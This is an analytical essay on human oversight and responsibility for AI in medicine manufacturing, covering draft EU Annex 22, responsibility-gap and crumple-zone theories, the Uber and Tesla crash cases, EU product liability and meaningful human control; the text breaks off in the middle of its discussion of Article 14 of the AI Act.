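For non-critical uses, qualified staff would always be responsible for ensuring that such models' output is suitable. It isn't clear whether the AI-written batch summary is a non-critical use, but if the reviewer relies on it to learn about deviations, the safer reading is that it is critical. The plant could argue that the summary has no direct impact because the reviewer makes the decision. However, the draft elsewhere calls for testing and monitoring models that inform a person's decision, so a human decision can't by itself make a use non-critical.

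A firm may test a model less thoroughly if an operator makes the final decision, but it must then write the operator's responsibility into the description of the model's intended use. It must also monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual process, and keep records of the reviews. The operator may have to check every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the firm has tested the model.

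Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes this as a trade in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. He thinks the human side is harder because most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently. Suppose the plant hides 20 faulty summaries among the real ones, with safeguards against releasing anything based on them, and the reviewer catches 18. Her measured catch rate is 90%, but with only 20 trials her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. A useful measurement might take hundreds of hidden errors, and she might start to recognise them.

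Under the draft, a model's acceptance criteria should also be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. If inspectors now catch 95% of cracked bottles, a camera that catches 93% would fail. The plant can apply this rule only if it knows how well its inspectors perform. In the opinion article *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) writes that most organisations have never measured the error rates of their human processes. He offers no survey to support this, but anyone who has tried to find such a figure will find the claim believable.

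Firms should consider having a model mark a case "undecided" when its confidence is low. They should also examine which features of the data led to its decisions, and monitor whether the data it receives in use still resemble the data they tested it on.

One of Bhandari's clients shows why that last requirement matters. The client's AI tool read deviation reports and proposed a risk rating for each, and its quality team approved the ratings one at a time. A periodic review then compared several months of ratings by site and found that one site's deviations were always rated medium or low. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The model gave low scores to reports that lacked words it had learned, such as "sterile", and some of those deviations should have been rated high.

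People had reviewed every output, as FDA would later demand of Purolea, and each rating had looked plausible. The pattern appeared only when someone compared the ratings. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data it wasn't trained on. This is a consultant's account of an unnamed client, so nobody can check the details, but the mechanism is believable. A more attentive reviewer reading one report at a time might well have approved the same ratings.

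### Industry's objections

The draft drew about 1,300 comments. At a February meeting (EMA, 2026), industry associations asked for a more flexible approach that could allow language models even in critical uses, if a robust risk-based framework supported it. The regulators replied that they had no position yet on these points.

Drapeau explains why the draft's tests are hard to apply to a language model. A firm must show that its test data played no part in training, but it can't inspect the enormous collection of text the developer trained the model on. It should find out why the model made a decision, but the model's explanation is more generated text, which may not describe the actual computation. A low confidence score should trigger the "undecided" mark, but a language model can assign a high probability to a false sentence. The firm should also control changes to the model, but a supplier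 that runs it remotely may change it without telling anyone.

Although this could be a good case for keeping the exclusion, Drapeau proposes qualifying the person and the system together. His model is the aseptic process simulation, in which staff at a sterile plant carry out a full production run with a nutrient liquid in place of the drug. If microbes grow in the liquid, the run fails, whether the equipment or someone's technique was at fault. Similarly, a named reviewer would have to show that she can catch specific errors, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, when using a given version of a system for a given task.

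The proposal is sensible because it tests what the signer will do, but it could become expensive. With 12 reviewers, five tasks and a supplier that changes the model every month, the plant might have to reassess 60 combinations a month. Firms would be tempted to decide that most updates were too small to require reassessment. Drapeau also concedes that a reviewer sees only the finished text and may have to catch failures that leave no visible trace in it.

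EMA took up these questions at a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts presented evidence in an open session on the first day, and the group drafting the annex reviewed it in private on the second. The questions in EMA's *Multistakeholder workshop on expert contributions to artificial intelligence guidance development* dealt mainly with guardrails, technical controls meant to prevent, detect or contain a model's errors. EMA asked what human oversight would still be necessary with guardrails in place, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. Industry speakers led every topic on EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), including the one on human oversight and accountability.

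The workshop suggests that EMA may relax the exclusion, but EMA hasn't said that it will. In February, EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027. According to Drapeau, the inspectors plan to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026, which would fit the later date. In a column dated 4 November 2026, Bhandari still describes the annex as a consultation draft.

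Firms that already use AI have obligations in the meantime. O'Sullivan told the Dublin forum that the company and the staff responsible for an activity are accountable for decisions they base on a model's output. Inspectors may ask about AI at the opening meeting and set aside time to examine it.

### A precedent in real-time release

Signers have given up a familiar kind of evidence before. Manufacturers traditionally tested samples of the finished product to show that a batch was good. In real-time release testing, they replace some of those tests with data from the manufacturing process. For example, a sensor might shine infrared light on tablets as a machine presses them and estimate how much drug each one contains. Under the international guideline ICH Q8, the process data typically include a valid combination of measured material properties and process controls.

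Sterile products show why this can be an improvement. The usual sterility test takes 20 containers from a large batch and gives microbes 14 days to grow. If 1% of the containers are contaminated, the chance that the sample includes one or more of them is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If 0.1% are contaminated, the chance is about 2%. A firm learns far more from a record showing that every part of the load spent 15 minutes at 121 degrees, if it has already shown that this treatment kills the microbes. Releasing a batch on such a record is called parametric release.

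Under the EU's Annex 17, the certificate of analysis still lists a property that the firm controls through real-time release testing, but gives the result as "complies if tested", with a footnote saying the property is controlled this way. The signer is therefore openly attesting to a well-supported prediction of the result, since nobody ran the test.

Regulators must approve this arrangement for the product beforehand. If the process data point to a failure, the firm must investigate and can't release the batch just because it passes the old test. The quality unit or Qualified Person still makes the release decision.

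The bottle-sorting camera fits this precedent well. The plant can try it on thousands of bottles whose condition it already knows, estimate how many cracked ones it misses and fix its settings. The AI-written batch summary fits much less well, because there is no single quantity to measure and no short list of possible errors. A summary that leaves out a serious deviation may read just as smoothly as one that includes it. To this extent, the line drawn in draft Annex 22 is reasonable, although "deterministic" is an imperfect name for it, since a model that makes the same omission every time is also deterministic.

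AI drafting can also change who answers for the evidence. When a laboratory analyst signs a test result, the Qualified Person relies on someone who can explain the result and answer for it. When the evidence is a thermometer reading, a technician has calibrated the thermometer against a known standard and signed for the calibration. If AI writes the deviation report and the reviewer is the first person to read it closely, the file may contain as many signatures as before even though one fewer person knows what happened. The reviewer then has to stand in for the author as well as check the report.

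Drapeau would reply that people are variable too, and that medicine factories have managed that variability for a century with training, procedures and named responsibility. That's true, and a tired technician may omit more from a report than software would. But people at different sites tend to make different mistakes, which a colleague may notice. A single model can repeat one mistake at every site that uses it, as Bhandari's client found on a smaller scale, though its consistency makes the mistake easier to find once someone compares results across sites. To know which arrangement is better, a plant would have to compare how often people and AI leave relevant deviations out of batch summaries.

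Ordinary software can catch some omissions without a better reader. If the plant's deviation log has four entries for a batch and the summary mentions three, the software can keep the batch in quarantine until someone explains the difference. The reviewer can then sign with good reason to believe that the summary covers every logged deviation, though she still has to judge whether it describes them correctly. The same check would not have caught the removal of Boeing's door plug, because nobody had logged it.

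## Who is responsible when the signer could not have caught the error

In the imagined medicine plant, the technician who ticked the box for a calibration he had skipped was to blame for the failed batch. Suppose instead that everyone did their job. The model that sets the reactor's temperature keeps learning from new batches, and one night it changes the target to 62.5 degrees, which is within the limits the quality unit approved. That week's main ingredient came from a new supplier and met its specification, but at 62.5 degrees it forms a by-product that the release tests don't cover. The reviewer reads the whole file, which contains no errors, and signs it, and eleven patients fall ill.

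Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether anyone is responsible for the harm when a reviewer approves an error she could not have caught. Some think that nobody may be. Others worry more that the reviewer will get the blame anyway, because her name is on the form.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the results as long as it behaves that way. If it doesn't, responsibility passes to the manufacturer. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement:

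1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. A machine that learns during use changes the rules by which it acts, so its maker can't predict what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Its operator often can't control it either, because it works too fast, handles too many variables or has information that she lacks.
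4. So for some of the machine's actions, nobody had enough control to be responsible.

One of his examples is a lift in an office tower that learns the building's traffic by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but a system that learns this way must make some errors along the way.

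Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents, such as when a technician on Earth steers a vehicle into a hole on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. He is content for society to bear the loss in such cases, but worries that learning machines will make them much more common, including where people get hurt.

### Objections to the argument

Responsibility may need less knowledge than Matthias assumes. Someone who drops bricks from a roof is responsible if she hits somebody, even though she didn't know whom she would hit. Similarly, managers who let a model keep learning know that it will sometimes choose badly. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge in a footnote, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee that a given lift will. But people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing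 how it will turn out. If the plant makes 1,000 batches a year and its managers expect one in 500 to go wrong in some unknown way, they have accepted about two bad batches a year. They can be asked to justify that number even though they can't predict which batches will be bad.

The claim about learning is also too broad for production. A supplier can stop a model from learning once it is in use, as Europe's draft Annex 22 would require for critical uses, and the plant can narrow the operating limits, so whoever leaves the learning switched on has made a choice. But a frozen model is still not fully predictable. Matthias points out that people can examine a neural network only by testing it, and can't look inside to see what information it lacks. A frozen model could still have picked 62.5 degrees for an ingredient that nobody had tested it on.

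Matthias considers whether a human expert could check each output and take responsibility for it. For software that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, Matthias replies that if an expert were available, nobody would need the machine. That isn't true of a medicine plant, where the law requires a reviewer whether or not the plant uses AI. But the reviewer closes the responsibility gap only if she can find the error, and in the case of the eleven patients she couldn't.

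Most people would probably object first that somebody chose to install the system. Matthias partly accepts this, granting that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings, and that society sometimes adopts a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. His main reply is that we can't do without such machines, since traffic control or planetary exploration is too complicated for simpler ones. This is plausible for 16 lifts in a 90-floor tower, but much less so for a reactor that had run acceptably at 60 degrees for years, where the managers wanted faster batches and could have turned the system down.

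Being responsible for that choice doesn't make the managers blameworthy for the illness. They probably are to blame if they never tried the model on ingredients from different suppliers. But if they tested it thoroughly and set sensible limits, they took a reasonable risk that turned out badly. The objection therefore closes the gap only where managers were careless.

Some philosophers accept that such cases leave a responsibility gap. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) discuss Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller's argument that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being at fault, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions and kept the risk to each person as low as the technology allowed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know which precautions are reasonable for a bridge, while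 those for AI are still disputed. This is a good reply now, but it will get weaker as regulators and courts settle how much testing is enough.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think that Matthias described only part of the problem. They call his part the culpability gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for a wrong, and note that a large bureaucracy can produce one without any AI, through the problem of many hands.

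They add three other gaps. In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their own decisions to those who ask, like a doctor who can't tell a patient how her software arrived at a diagnosis. In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the software and won't disclose how it works. In an active responsibility gap, which exists before anything has gone wrong, the people who design or use a system don't realise they have a duty to prevent harm, or they lack the training or motivation to carry it out.

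All four could occur in the case of the eleven patients. The reviewer is blameless, and perhaps everybody else is too. The patients' families ask why the temperature changed, and nobody at the plant can tell them. They ask the regulator why it hadn't inspected the plant, and learn only that a purchased program ranks factories by risk. Long before that, the plant's engineers and the software supplier each assumed that the other was testing for unusual ingredients.

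Different gaps need different remedies. An insurance payout can help the families pay for treatment, but explaining the model's choice takes a separate tool. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "solutionism" for the belief that a new law or technical tool will be enough by itself. They propose addressing the gaps together by designing for meaningful human control.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the idea to human operators who take the blame when a complex system fails, although they had limited control over it. Blaming the operators protects the technology's reputation but harms them.

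Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, and the operators relied on a misleading reading. Managers had also kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. The presidential commission described such systemic problems but also wrote that the accident would have been minor “except for human failures”.

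Her second example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on this model, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish also argues that when authorities certify an autopilot, they treat it as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed.

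A medicine plant could put its reviewer in the same position. If it approves a summarising tool on the understanding that she will check every summary, any error that reaches a patient counts as one she missed, however well hidden it was.

Elish relies on a few well-known accidents and on how the press and official reports described them. She writes about perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and accepts that the operators made real mistakes. In her counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, months of inquiries had already put the fault on the manufacturer by the time the overdoses became public. She concludes that crumple zones are most likely to form right after a highly publicised accident. If a contaminated medicine takes four months to come to light, investigators may have time to look beyond the reviewer.

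### How the two diagnoses fit together

Matthias finds that for some harms nobody deserves the blame. Elish looks at who actually gets blamed, and often finds someone who deserves only part of the blame they receive. Either diagnosis can be true without the other. At Three Mile Island, the operators took most of the early blame, although managers had ignored warnings and could be held responsible. When the vehicle falls into the hole on Mars, nobody deserves or receives blame.

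A gap and a crumple zone can also occur together. Suppose the managers, engineers and supplier all acted reasonably before the eleven patients fell ill, but the newspapers still print the reviewer's name. The gap may help create the crumple zone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the philosopher John Danaher's concern that people who can't find anyone to blame may look for a scapegoat.

It matters which diagnosis is right, because the usual remedy for a responsibility gap makes a crumple zone worse. A company that fears a gap may require a named person to sign for every AI output. If that person can't realistically find the errors, the company has closed the gap only on paper and has created a crumple zone. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the existing concept of a gap defective and proposes replacing it with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and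 "control misalignments". Separating what people could have known from who had control is useful even if one doesn't adopt the new terms.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras.

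The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her first as a vehicle, then alternated between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it never recognized that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators had occasionally encountered people doing so.

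The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid violent stops for false alarms, and it gave the operator no alert during that second. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, for about five seconds. She looked up about a second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

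The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency had contributed. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking and reduced the crew from two operators to one. Its cameras could show whether operators were watching the road, but it rarely checked the recordings. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the collision “the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions” by Uber.

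The NTSB does not assign legal fault. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors charged nobody else. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*.

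Uber's engineers chose the one-second delay, its managers removed the second operator, and both could have foreseen that pedestrians would cross the road, so there was no responsibility gap. The case is only partly a crumple zone, because Vasquez was not powerless like a reviewer with an incomplete file. She had a steering wheel, a brake and several seconds to act. But the NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which Uber should have planned for, and she was the only person to receive a criminal penalty.

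### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide fault by percentages. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, on. He bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

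In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on the American site Electrek. The jury assigned the other 67% to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. It valued the losses at $129 million, so Tesla owed roughly a third of that, about $43 million, in compensation. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant's conduct and don't depend on its share of the fault.

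Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. A limit based only on Tesla's share of the compensation would cut the total by about $70 million. The attorneys general argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that punitive damages encourage companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

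Benavides's estate and Angulo say the jury heard enough evidence that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla says McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not any defect. It argued at trial that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. On 9 November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

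The two sides disagree partly about why McGee stopped watching. If Tesla's marketing led him to trust the car too much, Tesla helped weaken the human check its system depended on. An employer does something similar if it tells a reviewer that the summarising tool is almost never wrong and then blames her for believing it.

Neither crash supports Matthias's argument, because in both cases people could have foreseen the danger. But famous cases are a poor guide to how common responsibility gaps are. Prosecutors and plaintiffs both need a defendant, so a harm that was nobody's fault is much less likely to end up in court.

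### The new EU rules on defective products

Strict liability for products, which the EU has had since 1985, avoids some of this difficulty. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, replaces the 1985 rules for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules, even if they injure someone years later.

The new directive expressly makes software a product, whether it runs on a machine in the factory or on the supplier's servers, and treats its developer as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. When courts decide whether a product was defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after its sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain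 liable for any harm that behaviour causes. This comes close to answering Matthias on compensation, because the manufacturer has to pay even if it could not have predicted what the machine did.

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from software updates under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. It can still escape liability if science and technology were not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this second defence. The second defence would probably fail in the case of the eleven patients because a competent laboratory could have found the by-product by looking, even though nobody at the plant knew about it.

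Victims must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but the directive makes this easier. Suppose a control model overheats a reactor, which bursts and scalds an operator. If he shows that his claim is plausible, a court can order the software supplier to disclose evidence such as the model's logs and test results. If the supplier refuses, the court presumes that the software was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the software broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

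Even with the logs, the operator may be unable to work out what the model did. If the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court will presume a defect, or its link to his injury, once he shows that it is likely. The supplier can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive also treats shared fault differently from the Florida verdict. A manufacturer liable for a defect can't reduce what it owes the victim because a third party, such as a careless driver, also helped to cause the harm. Under that rule, a jury that valued the losses at $129 million would have made Tesla owe all of it, and Tesla would have had to recover McGee's share from him. (European courts rarely award anything like such sums, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages.)

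Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The scalded operator can sue the software supplier under the directive, but the plant can't use it to recover the price of a ruined batch. It also doesn't cover a claim that the plant rushed its reviewers. Such claims depend on national fault rules, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made some of them easier to prove where AI was involved.

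### Limiting what the signer answers for

One way to keep the signer from taking the blame for failures she could not have prevented is to hold her responsible only for errors that a competent reviewer could have found with the same information in the time given. This resembles the ordinary legal test for negligence, which compares a professional with a reasonably competent colleague. It also fits the EU's requirement that a Qualified Person have good grounds for relying on others.

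Suppose a batch file has 400 pages and the company allows 40 minutes for it, or six seconds a page. The AI summary omits a deviation that appears only on page 312, and reading the whole file properly takes four hours. Under the proposal, the reviewer doesn't answer for missing the deviation, but the manager who allowed 40 minutes may have to. If the deviation was on the first page, the reviewer answers for missing it. To settle a dispute, the plant could give the file to ten other trained reviewers for 40 minutes each and count how many find the problem. It would have to mix the file in with ordinary ones, since reviewers who know a batch went wrong will look much harder.

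The proposal gives sensible results in the earlier cases. It excuses the reviewer in the case of the eleven patients but not Vasquez, because a competent operator watching the road would probably have seen Herzberg in time. If Uber had told its operators to wait for the alarm, they would have had 0.2 seconds to react, which is too little time for even a competent operator to prevent the crash.

A reviewer who knows that 40 minutes is too little could still refuse to sign. If she signs a statement that she reviewed the whole file, she has said something false, and lack of time doesn't excuse it. The proposal therefore works only if she can record what she checked, or refuse to sign without being punished. The manager must also answer for the time he allows. Otherwise the company could reduce everyone's responsibility by giving reviewers less and less time.

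The most serious objection is that the victim may have nobody to pursue. The reviewer may correctly say that no competent person could have found the error, the manager that he followed an approved procedure, and the supplier that its model stayed within the limits. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that victims are less likely to receive compensation when people can legitimately avoid blame.

Losing the reviewer as a defendant matters little in itself. On a salary of $100,000, she would need 430 years to earn the $43 million in compensation that the Miami jury awarded against Tesla. A patient made ill by a defective medicine would normally claim against the company under strict liability.

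The objection is stronger where victims must prove fault. A company is often liable because one of its employees was negligent, so a rule that excuses the employee can excuse the company too. This could affect someone injured after a faulty repair, or a business that lost money because of a bad schedule. In these cases, any rule that limits the signer's responsibility should also make the company liable for the rest, as the UK has legislated for self-driving cars. Insurance or a public fund could pay when the company is bankrupt.

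Nyholm and Lang, writing about opaque AI in healthcare, suggest that the people involved could voluntarily take some responsibility for harms that aren't strictly their fault. This is a poor way to secure compensation, since a company is least likely to volunteer when the sum is large. It is more promising for things money doesn't provide. The head of quality could meet the eleven patients and explain what the plant has learned about the by-product and what it has changed, without pretending that the reviewer should have found the by-product.

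## What makes human oversight meaningful

It is fair to hold a reviewer accountable for errors that a competent colleague would have caught, but a company can arrange her work so that even a competent colleague would miss them all. Human oversight is meaningful, or "effective" as some writers say, when the people doing it have the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome. This definition leaves open how much of each is enough and whether anyone has to be present when the system acts. Philosophers have offered two fuller accounts, one focused on the whole arrangement, including the people who designed the system, and the other on the person on duty.

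### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) pointed out that the idea had wide support but policy-makers and engineers had no detailed theory of it. Their own theory draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it would respond to strong reasons to act differently, and if the process is the person's own. Someone whose agoraphobia stops them from going into the street to help a stranger doesn't meet the first requirement, because they see the reason to go but can't act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, which gives them two conditions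 for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. A good record doesn't prove this, because the system must also respond properly if the facts change. For example, an image classifier correctly told wolves from huskies, but it did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

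The reactor model that harmed eleven patients had the same fault. The plant wanted faster batches only if the medicine stayed safe. Suppose 62.5 degrees had given pure batches with the old supplier's ingredient. When the new ingredient made that temperature unsafe, the model should have lowered it, but no sensor measured the by-product. The plant could have discovered this by testing small laboratory batches with ingredients from several suppliers. It could also have avoided using the model with unfamiliar ingredients, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't safely handle cyclists.

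In batch release, the AI summary tracks the reviewer's reasons if it would include any serious deviation that occurred. The plant can test this by adding deviations to old files and checking whether the tool reports them.

It is harder to say whose reasons count. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on a distinction between reasons close to an action, such as wanting to brake now, and more distant ones. It notes that a system can track the close reasons perfectly while failing to track the distant ones. For example, software may finish a batch before an operator's shift ends, as she asked, but fail to produce a medicine that patients can safely take, which is what she ultimately wants.

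Researchers also disagree about whether someone acting for bad reasons can have meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* cites the opposing view that the system must respond to the reasons people ought to have, not just the reasons they act on. Counting the commander as in control makes sense for assigning blame. But a regulator deciding whether to permit a system needs the stricter standard, because a reactor that reliably follows a reckless manager's instructions is still dangerous.

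Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This person may not be directly involved when the system acts. An airline pilot normally defers to the collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. If he failed to check beforehand that the cockpit would let him do his duty, his responsibility for a crash can trace back to that failure. But he also relies on engineers and inspectors, and if they failed to do their jobs, responsibility may trace back to them.

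Tracing can fail even when each person is well informed about part of the situation. In the two philosophers' example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. At the plant, the supplier's engineers may know that the model has seen only one source of the ingredient, but think batch quality is the plant's responsibility. The head of quality knows he answers for the approved range of 58 to 63 degrees, but believes the model allows for different suppliers. Similarly, the batch reviewer knows from signing that she will answer for the release, but she doesn't know what the summarising tool tends to leave out.

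### What the person on duty needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

| Condition | Batch release | Reactor temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power: she can make a relevant difference | The batch stays in quarantine unless she signs | She can reset the target before the batch spoils |
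| Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation and her options | She can find a serious deviation in the time allowed | She can tell a bad target from a good one |
| Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out | She is rested enough to read page 312 properly | She stays attentive through a night of uneventful changes |
| Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk | She cares more about bad batches than about the shipping target | She will override a doubtful setting even if she then has to write a report |

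An overseer does not gain causal power from what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as pressing a broken stop button or taking action that her workplace ignores. According to the FDA letter, the drug company's quality unit could not fully exercise its authority, which is a problem of this kind. Rules meant to improve an overseer's intentions can also worsen them. A duty to explain each override may make her more careful, but it may also lead her to let a bad output pass because she doubts she could justify rejecting it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers can't prevent bad intentions, but suggests that a more satisfying job makes good ones more likely.

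On this account, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a responsible person with fitting intentions. If a reviewer couldn't have known about an error, as a company might argue in its defence after an accident, she wasn't an effective safeguard against it, and the company shouldn't have counted her as one when it approved the system. People's own sense of responsibility seems to depend on similar conditions. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

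Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" knowledge and power undefined because different jobs need different amounts. This is sensible in philosophy, but it makes the standard hard to apply in a plant, where a manager who allows 40 minutes to review a file and one who allows four hours can both claim to allow enough.

### Which condition fails first as decisions speed up

In the reactor example, the operator needs five minutes to understand a changed target and one minute to reset it. Even if an alarm alerts her at once, what she can do depends on how quickly the batch spoils. If it takes 20 minutes, she has time for both. If it takes four, she can still reset the target but can't first find out whether she should, so she has lost epistemic access. Only when it takes less than a minute does she lose causal power too. Sterz and colleagues describe the same order. With a few seconds'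 warning, an overseer may not have enough knowledge, and in extreme cases the chance to override passes before she can press the button.

The plant can delay the failure by giving her an action that needs less knowledge. To return to 60 degrees, which has worked for years, she only needs to know that something looks wrong. Sterz and colleagues similarly count a worker as effective if he reflexively hits the stop button when a factory robot is about to injure someone. But such an action wouldn't have helped the eleven patients, because nothing on the screen looked wrong.

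In batch release, a reviewer keeps her causal power however little time she has, because the batch cannot be released without her signature. If the company cuts the review from four hours to 40 minutes and then to four minutes, she can still refuse to sign, but she has less and less basis for refusing. An auditor who checks only whether release requires her approval will not detect this change.

Self-control can fail even earlier if decisions become more frequent as well as shorter. An operator who sees 288 temperature changes a day, nearly all of them right, may stop paying attention long before any single change is too fast for her. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which can be dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander.

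Tracking and tracing depend less on the operator's speed. A simple controller adjusts a steam valve faster than a person could, but the people who approved it can fully understand it. Tracing is more at risk when the model itself changes quickly. If engineers need two weeks to study a version and the model retrains every night, nobody understands the version that is running. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that involving a person doesn't guarantee effective oversight of systems that work at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. For such systems, human control has to come mostly from the people who set the plant's operating limits and decide when the model may change.

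### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In the imagined plant, the software supplier is the provider and the medicine company is the deployer.

Article 14(1) requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether the system is used as intended or misused in foreseeable ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*, paragraph 2). Article 14(3) requires safeguards that match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider builds these in or identifies them for the deployer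 to put in place.

Article 14(4) lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

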